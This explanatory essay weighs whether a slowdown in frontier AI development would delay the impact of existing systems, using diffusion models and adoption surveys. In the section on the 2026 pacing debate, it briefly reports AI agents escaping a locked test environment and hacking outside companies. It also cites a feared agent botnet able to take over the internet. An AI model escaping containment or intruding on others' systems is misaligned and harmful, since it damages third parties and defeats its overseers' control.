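# Would slower AI development delay the real-world impact of existing AI systems?

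## The argument and what it assumes

Building AI models and putting them to use are separate activities, mostly done by different people. A few companies train the models. Hospitals, banks, schools, software firms and private users then work out what the models are good for, which takes much longer. Many people who follow AI conclude that even if research slowed or stopped, existing models would keep changing workplaces and institutions for years. On this view, the world would lose few benefits from a slowdown, or get them only slightly later.

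An early version of the argument appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signers, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that society could meanwhile enjoy an "AI summer" in which people would "reap the rewards" of the systems they had and get a chance to adapt. They did not estimate how large the rewards would be.

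Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how people use AI, has put the claim more sharply. In *The Present Future*, Mollick (2024) wrote that GPT-4-class systems already had more capabilities than anyone had absorbed, and that years of change lay ahead even if development stopped that day. At the end of 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that "we could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". In a post quoted in March by gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he put the span at five to ten years and said that a substantial portion of white-collar work would change, often beyond recognition, even with the limitations of current models.

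The models Mollick had in mind in 2026 were much better than those of 2024, but the period of change he expected was no shorter. Perhaps new models add unused abilities as fast as people put existing ones to use. That would fit the claim, but it doesn't show how much of the change since 2024 would have happened with the 2024 models alone.

The software engineer Steve Newman wrote in late 2024, in *AI is Racing Forward*, that if development of foundation models (the large general models underneath most AI products) stopped, "we'd be a decade finding all the applications". He credits the observation to Rob L'Heureux. Newman did not believe that superhuman AI was imminent. In the same essay he listed work that models could not yet do, such as planning a marketing campaign or managing a room full of third-graders. On his view, a decade of new applications would still leave much human work untouched.

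### The pacing debate of 2026

The claim has mattered more since the summer of 2026, when companies at the frontier (those building the most capable models at a given time) began to discuss slowing their own development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces how this came about. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

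A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

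Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were almost entirely about safety. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026).

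The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival companies backed the September essay. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

The faster frontier models are improving, the more progress a slowdown would prevent. One common measure of that improvement is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, cited a January 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that time horizons on software tasks double every seven months. By November, METR's estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* was about 3.6 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the time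 horizon by a little over three and the second by about ten. AI is also doing more of the work of developing AI. According to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. So anyone who says today that a year's halt would make little difference is discounting a much larger improvement than Mollick was in 2024.

Several commentators argued that businesses would keep adopting AI even if frontier development slowed. According to an October commentary in The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, if frontier development paused tomorrow, companies would still have an "enormous backlog" of worthwhile uses for AI in customer service, finance, procurement and other functions. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, a set of replies to Amodei, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said that most business customers do not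 use the newest models and would not stop adopting AI because of a lack of newer ones. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, thought it made economic sense for companies to advance frontier AI only as fast as the market can absorb it.

Others expect a slowdown to speed up the use of AI. Mowshowitz expects that if more safety work somewhat slowed progress in raw capabilities, AI diffusion and sales would increase. Fist and Khan argue that temporary limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because talent and computing power could move to spreading AI through other fields.

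These are informed expectations, and some of the people who hold them sell AI products. None of them is backed by a measurement of what would be lost in a slowdown. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, posted on 1 September, Guthmann (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much economic and capabilities growth a halt or heavy pacing would take away over one year, five years and longer. He wrote that he had seen no great analysis of the question.

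### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Existing systems can do far more than people use them for.
2. Putting them to use takes years of organisational change.
3. That work does not need better models.
4. A slowdown would not itself disrupt that work.

Therefore a slowdown would delay little of AI's impact for years.

"Existing systems" here means the models that companies have trained by the time the slowdown begins, plus any later tuning and software that the slowdown permits. The gap between what these systems could do and what people do with them is often called a capability overhang. The argument in The National's commentary depends on this gap. Its writer points out that most firms surveyed report using AI somewhere, but relatively few have redesigned their work around it. An overhang is hard to measure because nobody knows what a model could do in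 a given firm until someone there has made it work.

The claim about years of organisational change concerns the deployment lag, the time between a capability becoming available and its effect on output, jobs or daily life. Part of that lag is adoption, a person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology. More of it is diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy, in depth of use as well as number of users. A firm may adopt AI in an afternoon by buying a subscription, but getting much out of it requires what economists call complementary investment, spending on the new processes, skills, data and equipment needed before a technology pays off. The National's commentator lists some of this work: connecting models to a company's own data, fitting them into older software, teaching employees to delegate to them, and settling who may decide what.

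A talk from August 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the sequence into four stages, using programming as the example. First, models acquire a capability. Developers then build products that make it usable, such as coding agents. Early users find out by trial and error which ways of working are effective. Finally, in the adaptation stage, whole organisations and professions rearrange themselves. The speaker expects adaptation to take decades and says it has not really started even in software engineering, where use of AI is far advanced. The usual precedent is electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Factory owners had electric power well before they redesigned their factories around it.

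A sceptic can agree with nearly everything up to this point. The disagreement is over whether the remaining work needs better models. An organisation that has yet to put AI to a particular use may lack time and skill, or it may have tried and found the model too unreliable. These two cases look much the same in a survey of adoption. The National's commentator cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The commentator takes this as evidence that the bottleneck is organisational, but the tools could equally be to blame, in which case the programmers needed a better model.

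The last premise gets the least discussion. Training (building a model) and inference (running the finished model for users) draw on the same supply of chips, and at present largely the same companies and investors pay for both. A slowdown might even help adoption if it freed chips and engineers for inference and products, but it could hurt adoption if it scared off investors, even though every existing model would still work. The National's commentator asserts that a slowdown "will not stall the AI economy" because companies would use the time to extract value from what they have.

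The conclusion can mean either that AI's impact would keep growing after a slowdown, or that the impact would arrive no later than it would have without one. Suppose an insurer would hand most of its claims work to AI in 2030 if models kept improving, but in 2033 if it had to rely on existing systems. Its use of AI would keep growing in both cases, but the slowdown would delay the handover by three years.

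In the sentences quoted above, Mollick and Newman claim only that growth would continue. That claim holds if organisations can carry on without better models. The summary at the head of PYMNTS's article makes a stronger claim, that a slower frontier "changes nothing for enterprises". Defending it requires showing that better models would not have made the work quicker or its results larger, which is much harder. People often offer evidence for continued growth as though it also ruled out delay.

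### What could slow down, and what could continue

A slowdown, in the broad sense, is any marked fall in the rate at which the best AI models improve. A halt is the extreme case, in which nobody trains a model more capable than today's. The argument depends heavily on what causes the slowdown, because the cause determines how much work on existing systems can continue.

The mildest kind of slowdown would be an agreed limit on pace. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay on a "waiting period", perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance future frontier models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his earlier proposals, which include checkpoints where a model that reaches a set level of capability could not advance or go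 into use without evidence of specific safety properties. The waiting period, as worded, restricts what a company does with a new model in its own research. Customers could have the model straight away, and companies could go on fine-tuning it (training it a little further for particular tasks), building software around it, making it cheaper to run and buying new chips.

Such a limit would also cause only a fairly short delay. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the median case, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by about two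 and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. Lifland stresses how uncertain these numbers are. He considers the measure helpful but far too weak, and would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

Whether an agreed limit counts as a slowdown also depends on the pace it is compared with. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Samuel Hammond, quoted in the same post, expects fully automated research to produce, at least every 24 hours, an advance that has lately taken three to six months. Compared with that pace, a company could improve its models faster than it does now and still have slowed down enormously, though a reader who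 expects the present rate to continue would see no slowdown.

A legal halt to large training runs is a different proposition. The Future of Life Institute asked for a temporary one in 2023, with a government moratorium if the labs would not act, and in August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause development. What might carry on under a halt is the subject of Guthmann's list, which is the most concrete description available. He supposes that:

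- the best current models, or equals of them a year from now, are open-weight, so that anyone with the hardware can run them;
- a team may still fine-tune a model each year, with something like a hundredth of the computing power that went into training it;
- developers may improve the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and the interfaces through which other programs call on it;
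- firms may invent new workflows and company structures;
- engineers may make data centres run the models more efficiently, which would tend to make inference cheaper.

New chips are not on the list, but a rule against large training runs need not stop anyone from making them or using them for inference.

Under Guthmann's terms, a model with several years of tuning, a better harness and cheaper computing would be considerably more useful than it was on the day of the halt. This continued improvement makes it easier to believe that adoption could continue without new models, so the argument would be weaker under a stricter rule. Lifland favours a pause on all AI research and development, which might include some of the tuning and efficiency work that Guthmann would allow, depending on how lawmakers defined it. The 2023 letter was closer to Guthmann's version, because its signers wanted researchers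 to keep making existing systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy.

Progress could also slow without any rule, because the methods stop working as well. Newman reports that critics suspected a plateau in late 2024, citing a lack of advance in core intelligence since GPT-4, but progress since then has contradicted them. If the methods did stall, companies could still do everything on Guthmann's list. They would have a strong commercial reason to, since products and cheaper inference would be the main ways left to compete. They could also keep training new models, but with smaller gains.

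The remaining possible cause of a slowdown is a loss of funding. Here too the law would restrict nothing, but fine-tuning, software, data centres and new chips all cost money, and falling investment could reduce spending on them as well as on training new models. Published weights would still be available if the company that trained them went bankrupt, but it is much less certain that anyone would keep selling access to a large model at today's prices. A technical stall could also lead to a loss of funding if investors had paid for progress that did not come. The premise that a slowdown would not disrupt adoption is therefore fairly safe for an agreed limit and most doubtful for a financial collapse.

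### Harms as well as benefits

People usually make the argument to reassure others that a slowdown would sacrifice little, because the benefits of AI are already on their way. But the four premises apply to harms too. If existing systems have years of unused potential, some of it is potential for fraud, propaganda and the loss of jobs. Mollick forecast "disruption" over the coming ten years. If he is right, a halt meant to protect office workers would come too late for many of them.

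If a slowdown delays the harms that depend on better models, it also delays the benefits that depend on them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By his account, today's models can't yet do this, so a slowdown could postpone the danger. He also hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If those cures need models that don't exist yet, a slowdown postpones them too. It isn't fair to assume that the harms require future models while the benefits need only present ones without examining each case.

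The harms of AI may still spread faster than its benefits. Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated impersonation, told PYMNTS that new methods of attack spread in weeks while defence moves "at the speed of procurement". In bank contact centres, he sees fraud change about three to six months after each new capability is released. Autonomous agents already file claims, forge the paperwork and pass the voice check on the follow-up call. Colman sells the defences, so he has reason to stress the gap, but it is plausible because fraudsters don't need approval from an IT department. If he is right, criminals would have comparatively little left to discover in existing systems when a halt began, while banks would have barely started and would gain time to catch up.

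## How a deployment lag changes the timing of a delay

Suppose a new capability takes ten years to spread through an economy. Most of AI's effect on that economy over the next few years will then come from systems that already exist. Whether a two-year halt in development would therefore make little difference depends on what organisations are doing during those ten years. The halt could delay AI's impact by the full two years but only later on, cause no delay at all, or cause a large delay within five years.

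Three simple models show how a deployment lag changes the timing of a delay. Their numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates. A unit of impact can stand for extra output, jobs lost or frauds committed, since the arithmetic is the same for benefits and harms. In most of the examples, the baseline (what happens without a halt) adds one unit a year, so an economy one unit behind the baseline is also one year behind it.

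### A fixed lag

Suppose research adds one unit of eventual impact each year, and each unit arrives evenly over the following ten years. After ten years, the economy receives one unit a year, made up of a tenth of a unit from each of the past ten years of research. Then research stops for two years and resumes at its old rate.

When research resumes, the economy is only 0.2 units short of the baseline, because the missing research would barely have begun to pay off. The shortfall then grows by 0.2 units a year, reaching 0.8 at year 5 and 1.8 at year 10, before leveling off at 2 in year 12. For most of the decade, impact arrives at 0.8 units a year instead of one, a difference that anyone who couldn't see the baseline might miss. But the economy still ends up two years behind, just as it would have with no lag.

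If research never resumed, five units from earlier work would still reach the economy: 3.75 in the first five years and the other 1.25 by year 10, after which growth would stop. In the baseline, the economy would receive 5 units by year 5 and 10 by year 10.

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) gives a starker version, A(t) = T(t − w), where A is the level of technology in practice, T is the level that practice would reach if every new technique spread instantly, and w is the lag in years. With a ten-year lag, a two-year halt makes no difference to practice for a decade, and then practice stands still for two years, so a study carried out in year 9 would find that the halt had no effect.

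Forecasts of farm productivity follow a similar pattern. USDA Economic Research Service's *Sustained public investment in research supports longrun agricultural productivity growth* (2015) compares several levels of public research funding from 2010 onwards. Productivity growth differs little between them in the first decade, because research takes so long to affect farming, but the differences grow later. A government that judged a funding cut by its first ten years would therefore miss most of the harm. Over the forty years to 2050, growth averages 1.46 per cent a year if funding rises by 1 per cent annually after inflation, for a total gain of about 79 per cent. If the government cuts funding by a quarter in 2014 and never raises it again, even to match inflation, growth averages 0.63 per cent a year, for a total gain of about 29 per cent. The long lag is an assumption of the forecast,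 so the forecast illustrates the pattern but does not confirm it.

All of this assumes that research never makes up the lost years, but it might if computing power kept growing while training was on hold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that leaves a pause with more computing power than it had at the start, and so crosses the later milestones faster. Suppose that after a two-year halt, research runs at 1.5 units a year until year 6, when the frontier is back where it would have been. In the fixed-lag model, impact then never falls more than 0.6 units behind the baseline, and it catches up in year 16. Here the lag does protect the economy, because the frontier recovers before most of the shortfall arrives. But the recovery depends on somebody buying chips throughout the halt, and it is less welcome where AI causes harm. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,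 warns that computing power left unused under an agreement could make progress dangerously fast once the agreement ends.

### A backlog

In the fixed-lag model, each capability takes ten years to deploy, however many others organisations are working on at the same time. But real firms have a limited number of people who can redesign their work. Suppose organisations can absorb at most k units of capability a year, B units are already waiting, and baseline research supplies at least k units a year. A halt of D years doesn't slow this absorption if B is at least kD and research again supplies at least k units a year afterwards. The first condition ensures that the backlog lasts through the halt.

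If k = 1 and B = 5, a halt of up to five years does not delay impact. Organisations stay fully occupied, and the only difference is that the queue is shorter when research resumes. A seven-year halt would leave them with nothing new to deploy for the last two years, and they could never make up that time because they were already working at full capacity before the halt.

The National's commentary *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) relies on something like the backlog model when it says that most businesses are nowhere close to exhausting the AI they already have. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Goal*, a set of lecture slides on the business novel of that name, describes a plant whose three departments can process 100, 75 and 110 units a week. The plant produces 75 units a week, and speeding up either of the other departments would not increase that. By the same logic,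 if 150 units are waiting at the slow department, the one before it can shut for two weeks without reducing the plant's output. In the backlog model, AI research is the fast department and organisational change is the slow one.

According to the slides, once a plant speeds up its bottleneck, another part of the system becomes the bottleneck. Similarly, if organisations learned to absorb AI much faster, perhaps with AI's help, they would work through the backlog of existing AI capabilities, and the speed of research would begin to limit how quickly AI has real-world effects.

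Suppose that organisations can absorb one unit a year but research supplies only half a unit. With five units waiting, the queue would run out in year 10 without a halt. A two-year halt would make it run out in year 8, and from year 10 onwards the economy would be one unit behind where it would otherwise have been, which is two years of research at half a unit a year. So a large backlog today doesn't guarantee that a halt would cause no delay, because it also matters whether the backlog is growing or shrinking.

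Two other weaknesses of the model are that it treats all units as equally valuable and lets organisations take them in any order. A firm that starts to automate its claims office in 2029 will probably buy the best system on sale that year. If a halt means that the best system dates from 2026, the firm may get less out of the same amount of work, even though its queue never emptied.

Different firms also have different queues. According to an index from the payments company Ramp, cited by PYMNTS, the top 1 per cent of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. These heavy users may have much shorter queues than everyone else. If so, a halt would slow them down but have no noticeable effect on the average firm.

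### Catching up with the frontier

Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with their own fixed lag. They thought it unreasonable to suppose that the lag had nothing to do with how profitable the unused techniques were. In their second model, practice approaches the frontier at a speed proportional to the distance between them:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

When the gap is wide, organisations have many profitable things left to do, so practice advances quickly. Its advance slows as the gap closes. The constant φ is the rate at which organisations absorb what is available, so with φ = 0.1 they close the gap at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Nelson and Phelps made φ depend on managers' education because better-educated farmers had tended to take up new methods sooner. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) proposes the same equation for countries that import their AI, with a speed that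 depends on factors such as openness to trade and the skills of the workforce.

If the frontier advances by one unit a year and φ = 0.1, practice settles ten units behind it and advances at the same rate. If research then halts permanently, practice makes a fraction (1 − e^(−φt))/(φt) of the progress it would have made in the baseline over the next t years. This is 91 per cent over two years, 79 per cent over five and 63 per cent over ten. Practice is about two months behind the baseline after two years, a little over one year behind after five, and 3.7 years behind after ten.

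A halt slows progress in practice more when absorption is faster. With φ = 0.5, practice trails the frontier by only two units, so fuller use of existing systems can add much less. After a halt, practice makes 63 per cent of its baseline progress over two years and 37 per cent over five. A halt would affect a country that was unusually good at adopting AI sooner than one that was bad at it.

The table shows the effect of halting research for two years and then resuming it at the old rate. The figures are in units behind the baseline, and one unit here equals one year.

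| Model | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 12 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag, impact spread over ten years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed lag, all impact after ten years | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Backlog of five units, one absorbed a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch-up, φ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Catch-up, φ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A slowdown has a smaller effect than a halt. If research ran at half speed for those two years, the shortfalls in the fixed-lag and catch-up rows would be half as large. Even a halt, on Guthmann's terms, would let existing systems keep improving, so T would rise slowly and practice would lose less than shown here.

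Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same equation to rival countries. The follower is six months behind the leader in AI and closes about a tenth of the gap each month by picking up the leader's methods, while also doing its own research. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to draw level, twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Gan took the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project and fitted the equation to them, so they aren't evidence that AI spreads in this way. But they show how catching up can take longer than the original lag. An economy ten years behind a halted frontier would grow more and more slowly as it caught up, rather than growing at its usual pace for ten years. In the example with φ = 0.1, practice takes 23 years to close nine-tenths of the gap.

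### When the frontier accelerates

The examples so far assume that the frontier moves in equal steps. If the frontier, T, instead grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5, or about 65 per cent a year, and φ stays at 0.1, practice settles at a sixth of the frontier's level and grows at the same rate. Five years into a permanent halt, practice has nearly tripled. Without the halt it would have grown twelvefold, so practice is at about 24 per cent of its baseline level.

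Waiting longer would not help, because organisations working only with existing systems could never raise practice above the frontier on the day of the halt. That frontier is six times the level of practice on that day, and in the baseline, practice would have passed it after about 3.6 years.

This makes a large capability overhang ambiguous evidence about the effect of a halt. In the catch-up model, the gap as a proportion of practice settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by φ, which here is five to one. The gap may therefore be wide because organisations are slow or because the frontier is moving fast. If the frontier is moving fast, the baseline also quickly outgrows anything that existing systems can deliver. A huge overhang therefore doesn't show that a halt would lose little impact, and the loss could be very large.

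However, the result depends on the form of the equation. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) consider that distance may make catching up harder, perhaps because the newest technology is too unlike what a follower already uses. In their logistic version, the proportional growth that a follower gets from catching up levels off as the gap widens, and a follower that learns too slowly keeps falling further behind. They tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic one. Their estimates implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of these did fall further behind.

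Suppose that practice starts at 1 per cent of the frontier, the frontier grows at a rate of 0.5, and practice can grow at no more than 0.3. One justification for such a limit is that people learn a technology from existing users, who are few at first. Under these assumptions, the position of the frontier hardly matters in the early years. Practice is at 98 per cent of its baseline level five years into a halt, 85 per cent after ten years and 54 per cent after fifteen. The Nelson–Phelps equation gives 28 per cent after five years if practice has the same starting point and φ is set so that practice keeps pace with the frontier before the halt.

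Benhabib and Spiegel studied whole countries, some with very little schooling, and we can't tell from their data which equation suits firms learning to use AI. But two reasonable accounts of catching up can lead to almost opposite answers for the first five years.

### Why continued growth does not rule out delay

Figures from before and after a halt could show that impact had kept growing. To show that the halt had delayed nothing, one would also need to estimate what the impact would have been without it, which nobody can observe.

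Semafor wrote in July 2026 that current capabilities could spur a "years-long wave of innovation" even if frontier development stopped. That is a claim about growth, and it holds in all three models, whether the economy loses nothing or has fallen to a quarter of its baseline level.

Even when adoption follows its own timetable, a halt in AI development can leave AI's impact growing but smaller than it would have been. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models AI capability as growing exponentially, while the share of automatable tasks that firms automate follows a separate S-shaped curve. Suppose that AI can do a fifth of all work on the day of a halt and that firms use it for a tenth of that. Five years later they use it for half, so AI's share of all work has risen from 2 to 10 per cent. If AI could have done two-fifths of all work by then without the halt, its share would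 have been 20 per cent. The model may overstate the loss, because it assumes that firms adopt new capabilities at the same rate as old ones.

The size of a delay also depends on whether one measures it in years or in impact. In the exponential example, suppose the frontier halts for two years and then resumes its old growth rate. Practice eventually runs two years behind its baseline, as it does when progress is steady. But because growth is exponential, being two years behind leaves practice at only 37 per cent of its baseline level. If the impact is harm, people are spared the other 63 per cent for the time being.

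### What decides between the models

The effect of a delay depends largely on whether organisations work on many capabilities at once or queue them. One way to tell is to look at what happens when AI companies release better models more often. If firms start more projects, or get more out of the projects they have, then new research is reaching users and a halt would eventually delay AI's real-world impact. If the new capabilities only lengthen the list of things to try, the backlog model is closer to the truth. Probably both happen. A programmer whose coding tool switches to a better model overnight has no queue and little lag, whereas a hospital with one small IT department may have a queue that lasts for years.

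The longer the deployment lag, the later any loss from a delay appears, and a long lag puts most of it beyond the first few years. Measured lags for earlier technologies therefore help estimate this timing, but the lag might change during a halt. Hindustan Times' *AI's Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing* suggests that if companies merely believed AI was slowing, they might invest in it with more confidence because it would be changing less quickly.

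In the steady catch-up example, absorption would have to speed up by about 12 per cent to cancel the effect of a permanent halt over two years, and by about 39 per cent to cancel it over five. Both seem possible. Over ten years no speed-up would be enough, because practice would have to close the whole gap. A long halt could also slow absorption. Nelson and Phelps found that education pays more the faster technology advances, because educated managers are valued for adapting to change. In a long halt, firms would have less reason to pay for that skill.

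The effect of a halt also depends on the path the frontier would otherwise have followed. With φ at 0.1, a permanent halt leaves practice with 79 per cent of its baseline growth over five years if the frontier had been advancing steadily, but only 18 per cent if it had been growing exponentially at a rate of 0.5. AI's measured abilities have lately improved much faster than that, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to an employer, so nobody knows what rate to use in the equation. If AI research is speeding up because AI does more of it, even a constant exponential rate understates the progress a halt would forgo. If today's methods are about to stall, a halt would prevent little progress and could delay little, however organisations adopt AI.

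## How far use trails ability today

The capability overhang is the gap between how much people use AI and how much it could do for them, and the figures for both vary widely. In 2026, estimates of the share of businesses using AI ranged from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths. On tests of realistic work, the best models scored from 3 per cent to more than 80 per cent, depending on the test and how its makers defined success.

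### How many people and businesses use AI

The lowest estimates of use come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May. An analysis of the same survey by the office company WeWork, cited in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, put the share at 21.7 per cent in July.

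These figures count a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 100,000, and most American firms are small. Data to August in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* show about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Bureau put to firms last winter. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those asked. It found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

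The wording of the question matters as much as the weighting. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use in "producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that some respondents answered no because they did not think their business produced either, and others left out the AI they used for hiring or accounting. When the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the measured rate nearly doubled, to 18 per cent. Joining the old figures to the new ones would therefore show a sudden rise in AI use that didn't happen.

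*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), from the payments company Ramp, reports that 56.8 per cent of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid for AI in October. Ramp can see the spending of more than 85,000 American firms, but Inc. Russia points out that its customers are keener than most on digital financial tools, and that its data can miss free accounts and employees' personal subscriptions. Those omissions could be large, since about half of the people who used AI for work in a March survey relied on a free version or a personal subscription. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,000 American adults, and InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026) reports the results.

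Surveys of workers show higher AI use than the Census Bureau's survey of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Bureau's figure of 18 per cent of firms with a survey of individuals in which 41 per cent used generative AI for work. The figures may differ because employees can draft emails with a chatbot without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form, and because large firms employ many of the workers who use AI.

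Surveys of executives give higher figures still, partly because they tend to count any kind of AI and have no two-week limit. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, that counted machine learning for data processing as well as chatbots. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports one of the highest rates, from a Goldman Sachs survey that covered only graduates of the bank's own training programme for small businesses.

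| Source of the figure | Whose use | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads | US firms with employees | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 21.7% (July 2026) |
| Allen | US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, in InfoCom | US adults | Any use in the past week | 50% (March 2026) |
| Ramp | US firms on its platform | Paying for AI | 56.8% (October 2026) |
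| Four-country survey in @IT | Firms, according to their executives | Any AI technology | 69% (winter 2025–26) |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | Graduates of its small-business programme | Owner reports using AI | 86% (August 2026) |
| Stanford AI Index, in The National | Organisations in its survey | AI in at least one function | 88% (2025) |

Adoption appeared to stall for a few months in late 2025. In November, Mint reported that the employment-weighted Census share, based on the old wording, had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 per cent in June to 37 per cent in September, and Ramp's count had levelled off after reaching 40 per cent. Mint's explanations included economic uncertainty, reluctant middle managers and disappointment with the results.

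The stall did not last. In the survey of individuals that Allen uses, work-related use grew fastest in the quarter that ended in November 2025. Ramp's share reached 46.6 per cent in December and rose by another ten points over the following ten months. Firms predicted their use of AI fairly accurately. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in late 2025 just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent reported using it.

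AI adoption has begun to level off again, at least among Ramp's customers, where the share paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August and 0.6 in September. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that adoption seemed to be near the top of its S-curve and that growth would have to come from more intense use.

### How much they use it

By August 2025, generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research cited by The National. That is a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged across users and non-users. The figure is more than a year old and has probably risen. But in the Epoch AI and Ipsos poll this March, 62.5 per cent of users did no more than one or two quick tasks with AI even on their busiest day, and only about 6 per cent used it heavily. Executives in the four-country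 survey used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent never used it.

Firms also use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI had it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

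Few organisations let AI work by itself. The Stanford AI Index found agent use in single-digit percentages across almost every business function. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, in the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 per cent of the small-business owners who used AI had agents, and 73 per cent spent nothing on AI or less than $100 a month. Only 15 per cent of all the owners said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a poll for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 6 per cent of workers who used AI automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

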